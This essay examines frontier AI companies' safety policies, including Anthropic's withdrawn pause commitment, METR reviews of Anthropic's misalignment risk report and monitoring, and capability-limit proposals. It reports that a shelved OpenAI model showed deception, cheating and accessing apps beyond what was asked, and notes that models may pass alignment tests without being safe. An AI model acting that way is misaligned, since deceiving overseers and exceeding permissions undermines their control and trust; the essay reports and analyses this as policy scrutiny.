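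That freedom can shrink after someone joins. Before accepting the job, Carlsmith agreed with Anthropic that he could write freely about AI if he made clear that he was speaking for himself, and that he would need approval only for writing about his own work there. One reader of Christiano's statement thought he had softened it because he was now a director, though another found it starker than his earlier writing. One critic said that working with OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano and the critic, to behave with low integrity.

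The more power people have, the less speaking openly excuses them. A researcher who cannot stop her company has done much of what she can by warning the public and objecting internally. Amodei can do much more than agree with a former employee on television. He may be right that stopping unilaterally would make things worse, but he has to defend the decision to continue, and being frank about the danger doesn't justify it.

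### How far the objection reaches

The complicity claim is much stronger against some people than others.

| | Capability researchers | Safety researchers at racing companies | Independent authors of plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the race | direct | mixed, since safer models are also easier to sell | small, unless a plan persuades a company to go ahead |
| Knowledge of the danger | varies | usually high | high |
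| Shared purpose | many want their company to win | some do, others would prefer a halt | usually none |
| Lending a good name | a little | often a lot | some, if companies cite them |

Capability researchers, who make AI more powerful, bear the most responsibility. One who is worried about the risk can argue that her company is more careful than its competitors, so keeping it ahead makes everyone safer. That defense requires the company to use its lead for safety even when that requires large sacrifices, and Carlsmith was not confident that Anthropic would. If she stays only because someone else would take her place, she is in George's position, and Lawson would say she is still to blame.

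The objection applies only partly to safety researchers inside these companies, depending on what they do. Studying deception in models and publishing the results helps every developer and regulator, while making a product reliable enough to sell may speed up the race. It can be hard to tell in advance which kind of work someone is doing. At OpenAI, Christiano contributed foundational work on training models with human ratings of their answers. This was alignment research, but it also helped make chatbots useful enough for millions of people to want one. One commenter on his new appointment thought any technical job at OpenAI was unethical because the company would use the work to build more powerful AI, but considered a seat on the board defensible.

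A safety researcher can therefore reasonably stay if her work reduces the risk by more than it helps the race, and if she could not do more good elsewhere. She should also be willing to say publicly what Hubinger said. These conditions are demanding, and she is a poor judge of whether she meets them, for the same reasons Carlsmith's readers worried about equity. It would help if she and a friend outside the industry decided, before she starts, what would count as failure.

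The objection barely applies to independent researchers who write minimal plans, such as Marius Hobbhahn and Buck Shlegeris. Advice on guarding a model against theft helps a racing company only in the sense that advice on fire exits helps a weapons factory. A researcher does become complicit if she helps a company knowing that it will use her plan to justify a step it would not otherwise have taken. If a company cites her plan but leaves out her estimate of the remaining risk, she can object publicly without risking a salary or equity.

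## Company safety policies since 2023: do minimal plans serve as cover?

Independent authors can object when a company misuses their work, but frontier developers also write minimal plans. These are usually responsible scaling policies, in which a company names abilities that would make an AI model dangerous and promises to have certain safeguards ready before it builds or releases a model with those abilities. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within a few months.

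Anthropic (2026) calls these promises if-then commitments. The company grouped the required safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels. It described the second and third in detail but left the fourth and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about what later models could do.

The early versions also contained a promise to pause. In a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic wrote that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. This went further than most minimal plans, because a company that kept the promise might have to pause while its competitors continued.

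### The argument in 2023

Holden Karnofsky had worked with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, to develop the idea and pitch it to companies. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), he wrote that the world would pause AI development if it were all up to him, though he was less sure about a pause that covered only some developers. He worried that because he wasn't campaigning for a pause, people might think he opposed one.

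Evan Hubinger, who had moved to Anthropic after three years at MIRI, welcomed the campaign for a pause but thought it had no coherent policy. He considered good scaling policies a necessary first step because a company would state in advance what would make it stop and what would let it continue. Some readers doubted that this amounted to a pause. One pointed out that if a company must complete a list of security measures before training its next model, it can avoid pausing by completing the list.

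Paul Christiano (2023) argued in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that a very good policy, properly carried out, might cut the risk about tenfold, because dangerous abilities would probably show up in tests before they caused a catastrophe. The company could then manage the danger or pause. He expected even early policies like Anthropic's to make a pause more likely and regulation easier to pass. He would have had significant reservations if he had thought they would make regulation harder.

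Christiano did not think such policies were enough. He thought a lasting global pause would reduce the risk significantly further if it were effectively enforced and covered computer hardware. But he thought governments were unlikely to agree to one without much clearer evidence of danger, and he didn't want it to be the only option. He was less sure about a pause in the West alone, which might drive development to countries with laxer rules. He also thought it was reasonable to complain that a company imposing a 1 percent risk of extinction is not "responsible", and he worried that the policies' name might give people a false sense of security.

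Simeon Campos, posting as simeon_c (2023), objected to much more than the policies' name in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*. He complained that Anthropic had listed dangerous abilities without stating what chance of disaster it would accept, and argued that the policies made the situation look better than it was and let companies oversell and underdeliver. He wanted to rename the policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments", and suggested that "catastrophic scaling" would be a better name if nobody could rule out a 1 percent risk of extinction. *Responsible Scaling*, from the think tank IAPS, compared Anthropic's policy with British government guidance and also recommended risk thresholds that others could verify.

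Pause campaigners were harsher. One commenter on Christiano's post wrote that Anthropic's framework created a perception of safety instead of safety, and that lobbying governments to adopt it would help AI companies keep scaling without being held accountable for the results. Another critic accused people in AI safety of lying to the public. This critic believed that many of them privately thought work toward human-level AI should already have stopped, and that supporting scaling policies was their latest way of hiding this view.

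Christiano and Campos both thought the danger was large and disliked the policies' name, but they disagreed about what would happen once companies adopted them. Christiano thought a published policy would give critics a standard to measure a company against and lawmakers something to build on. Campos expected companies to take credit for their policies and do less than they had promised.

### How Anthropic dropped the promise to pause

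On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with a third version. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay development in some situations, mainly those involving "highly capable" models, meaning ones that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

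| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| All competitors with such models can make that argument | Delay until its own safety is at least as good |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | A serious effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |
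| A careless competitor is close behind | No promise to delay |

Most minimal plans assume that a careless competitor is close behind, so Anthropic has given up its promise in the situation they address. If it goes ahead in a dangerous race on the grounds that other companies' models are dangerous too, it must explain its decision, compare its safeguards with theirs, describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation, and get approval from its board and from the trust that helps choose the board.

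Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, led the rewriting and defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). The old policy implied that Anthropic would have to protect its models from state-backed hackers once the models reached certain abilities, which the company's leaders thought could well happen within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this in time without pausing, potentially for years, or slowing down almost as much.

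He also thought that if Anthropic paused alone, people would accuse it of crying wolf, because the evidence would be ambiguous. Anthropic had switched on its third-level safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk from biological and chemical weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

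Karnofsky's most revealing reason is that the people assessing the risk knew that if they declared a model dangerous enough, the policy would require Anthropic to slow down or stop, at great cost and, he thought, with little benefit to the public. He described "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities, though he didn't think the company had made any unreasonable calls. Koessler and colleagues had warned in 2024 that limits on risk would give companies a reason to produce low risk estimates, and a limit on abilities seems to have had much the same effect.

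Karnofsky wrote that a voluntary pause had never been a core goal. METR's original description of the idea included an escape clause for companies whose competitors rushed ahead, and Anthropic had always kept the right to revise its policy. But he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled that in almost every conversation about Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's employees had called it an explicit commitment and urged the commenter to hold the company to it. The commenter made an exception for Karnofsky, whose statements had seemed consistent, though someone else disputed even that. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, also treats the first version of the policy as a commitment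 to pause.

According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Eliezer Yudkowsky said he had been right to call the policy empty and asked people to notice. A reader of the article asked where he had said so in advance.

Events support the 2023 critics on the promise to pause. Anthropic let people believe in a commitment, then withdrew it before having to act on it, which is close to what Campos meant by overselling. Christiano expected such policies to make a pause more likely, but that has not happened at Anthropic, whose policy he praised.

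The defenders did better on safeguards and regulation. Karnofsky believes the policy made Anthropic's models much harder to misuse for weapons, because a public goal got many busy departments to cooperate. California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, and both Anthropic and GovAI think those rules are partly based on the companies' voluntary policies. The rules are fairly weak, though. Karnofsky himself thought no government had come close to requiring specific ambitious safeguards, or a pause under certain conditions.

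### What would count as cover

A safety plan serves as cover if a company uses it to escape pressure, such as regulation or public anger, and the plan reduces the risk less than people believe. Low-tar cigarettes gave tobacco companies this kind of cover for decades. A plan can serve as cover even if the staff who wrote it sincerely believe in it.

How a company uses a minimal plan is better evidence of whether the plan serves as cover. The company might cite outside researchers' plans when it argues against regulation, adopt only the easy parts of a plan, or drop its promises when they start to restrict what it can do.

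Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before the promise had started to bind. Karnofsky said the company was correcting design flaws, not responding to a model that had become too dangerous. He also thought that waiting until the last moment would have sent a worse signal to other companies. The early withdrawal did give the public some warning, but Karnofsky said explicitly that the old promise would have become very burdensome if he had left it in place.

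The old policy probably gave Anthropic better cover than the new one does. Anyone who believed the company would stop on its own had less reason to want a law forcing it to. Karnofsky thought regulators might conclude from the change that companies' statements about safety were empty talk, or that they could not leave safety to the companies, and he considered both conclusions mostly true.

There is also some evidence that companies keep the cheaper safety measures. Anthropic wrote that it could implement its third-level safeguards at reasonable cost, but that the higher levels might be impossible to achieve alone. Karnofsky wants to get the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain". That is a sensible way for a safety team to choose its next project, but a company that always chooses this way will keep putting off the expensive measures, including any that turn out to be essential.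 Even the affordable measures can fail unnoticed. A blog post on Anthropic's latest risk assessment, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in the filters meant to stop people from using its models for chemical and biological weapons.

The evidence on lobbying is harder to interpret. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed his complaints about Anthropic, and Dario Amodei replied at length (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Calvin objected to the dropped pause and to a separate compliance framework that, he said, had no binding rules on how Anthropic uses models internally. He also objected to a draft bill the company had shared with Congress. The bill would have overridden significant parts of state law and, in Calvin's view, made it extremely hard for the federal government to block an AI company's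 models.

Amodei defended the flexibility of the new policy and the compliance framework as necessary, but conceded that Anthropic could have handled the bill better. He noted that the company had supported California's law when AI regulation was very unpopular, and had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. Mowshowitz thought the draft bill had some good provisions but was not clearly better than passing nothing.

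Anthropic has pushed for regulation in one place and tried to limit it in another. But Calvin's complaint is about the company's own bill and policies, not a plan by somebody like Marius Hobbhahn or Buck Shlegeris, so it is weak evidence that independent authors give companies cover. The scaling policy is a better example of an outsider's plan that companies adopted, since METR helped invent it. Lawmakers later built on it.

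### METR's verdict on Anthropic

Outsiders can also give a company cover by vouching for it. METR was in a position to do so in the autumn of 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a 186-page document published in August. Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It argued that its models were unlikely to be hiding strong abilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed. If they did, Anthropic thought its safeguards were "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

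Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Beth Barnes's safety standards had helped Shlegeris see how risky his own plan was. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk in July had indeed been low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

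Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report for their review and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions.

A company that wanted cover would get little from this review unless it quoted only the word "low". Even if that rating is accurate, its basis is temporary and people would still have reason to worry, because it depends on the models' limited capabilities and Anthropic is working hard to make them more capable.

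METR also examined the danger that AI will speed up AI research itself. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported the conclusion in its February report that this risk was very low. METR had much more access to private information when it reviewed the August report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

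Outsiders may find it hard to follow such judgments because the thresholds change. Anthropic revised its policy three more times between February and the end of May. By August it had also updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Revising a threshold can improve it, but a company that revises its thresholds every few months can also avoid crossing them.

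More access didn't mean that the public learned more. METR published a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and was free to share its overall conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That reason is believable, since competitors would benefit from a description of how AI speeds up research, but the removal means readers have to trust a conclusion they can't check. Of METR's reviews, this one could most easily serve as cover, even though METR was open about what was missing.

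Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' safety would be hard to verify even without redactions. Companies don't make standardized claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI might try to undermine human control. When a model does well on alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether its training made it safer or just taught it to pass the tests.

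### The model that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described high levels of deception. The model was also willing to go beyond what people had asked of it without checking back. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) says people had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. Customers would pay for that ability, but a deceptive model could use it to do more damage.

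OpenAI gave up a product it wanted to sell because the model did badly in alignment tests, which is good evidence that a safety standard can constrain a company. One that wanted only cover would have been tempted to explain the results away.

But the sacrifice was fairly small. Gangwar notes that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, so it had plenty of new products to sell. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*, so customers waited only a month or two longer than planned. The decision also came about three weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation, when the public was already alarmed and a deceptive model would have been unusually embarrassing.

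OpenAI also sets the standard itself. Withholding a model from customers doesn't stop a company from training a stronger one, so a slowdown in training would be more significant. Cotra writes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) after a series of incidents with misaligned models. Amodei counts a delay to Anthropic's model Mythos among the company's costly decisions.

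These delays complicate the critics' case, because Anthropic slowed some work in the same year that it withdrew its promise to pause. But the critics mostly worry about whether companies would accept a long pause. A company may accept a short delay when the danger is visible, yet refuse to promise a long pause that could make it lose the lead.

### Altman and Brockman's proposal

Anthropic said it could not promise to stop while others continued. An agreement among companies could solve that problem. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested one, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build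 superintelligence than surrender human control.

In effect, they proposed a shared responsible scaling policy. It would be less strict than the ban in the 2025 superintelligence statement, because a company with good enough safeguards could continue development. But it would go well beyond reducing harm within a race, because companies would agree to hold back together.

Such limits need a measure of ability. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Suppose a passage has N words, and p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first word before seeing it, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on:

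perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If the passage has two words and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the perplexity is (1/16)^(−1/2), or 4. On average, the model's uncertainty about each word was equivalent to having four equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on ability would set a minimum perplexity. Calculating perplexity takes little compute, and companies already track something very close to it during training.

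Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought that using it would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at long tasks without making it any better at predicting ordinary text.

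That side effect could make things worse, because both companies had recently slowed reinforcement learning for safety reasons. The obvious alternative is to limit the computing power used in training, as MIRI's draft treaty would, but researchers keep finding ways to get more capability from less computing power. A combination of measures might be harder to game than any single one.

Kaplan's objections therefore suggest that he wants the limits to work, and he and Pachocki had both signed the July petition for tools to slow AI research. But a company that wanted to avoid restraint could raise the same objections to every proposed measure. It would help if Anthropic named a measure it would accept.

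Anthropic's February policy also limits its room to refuse. The company promised that if all its competitors could show that catastrophic risk was contained, it would delay highly capable models until its own safety matched theirs. An agreement with outside checks might bring about that situation, but it would be hard to get every competitor to meet the condition. Karnofsky wrote in February that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat another company's pause as an opportunity, and an agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic would not bind those companies.

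Altman, Brockman and Kaplan have so far given up very little. A company gives up almost nothing by making a proposal, and only slightly more by publishing a few figures. The companies will have moved to coordinated restraint once they have agreed on a limit, they have let outsiders measure their models against it, and one of them has stopped at the limit with a competitor close behind.
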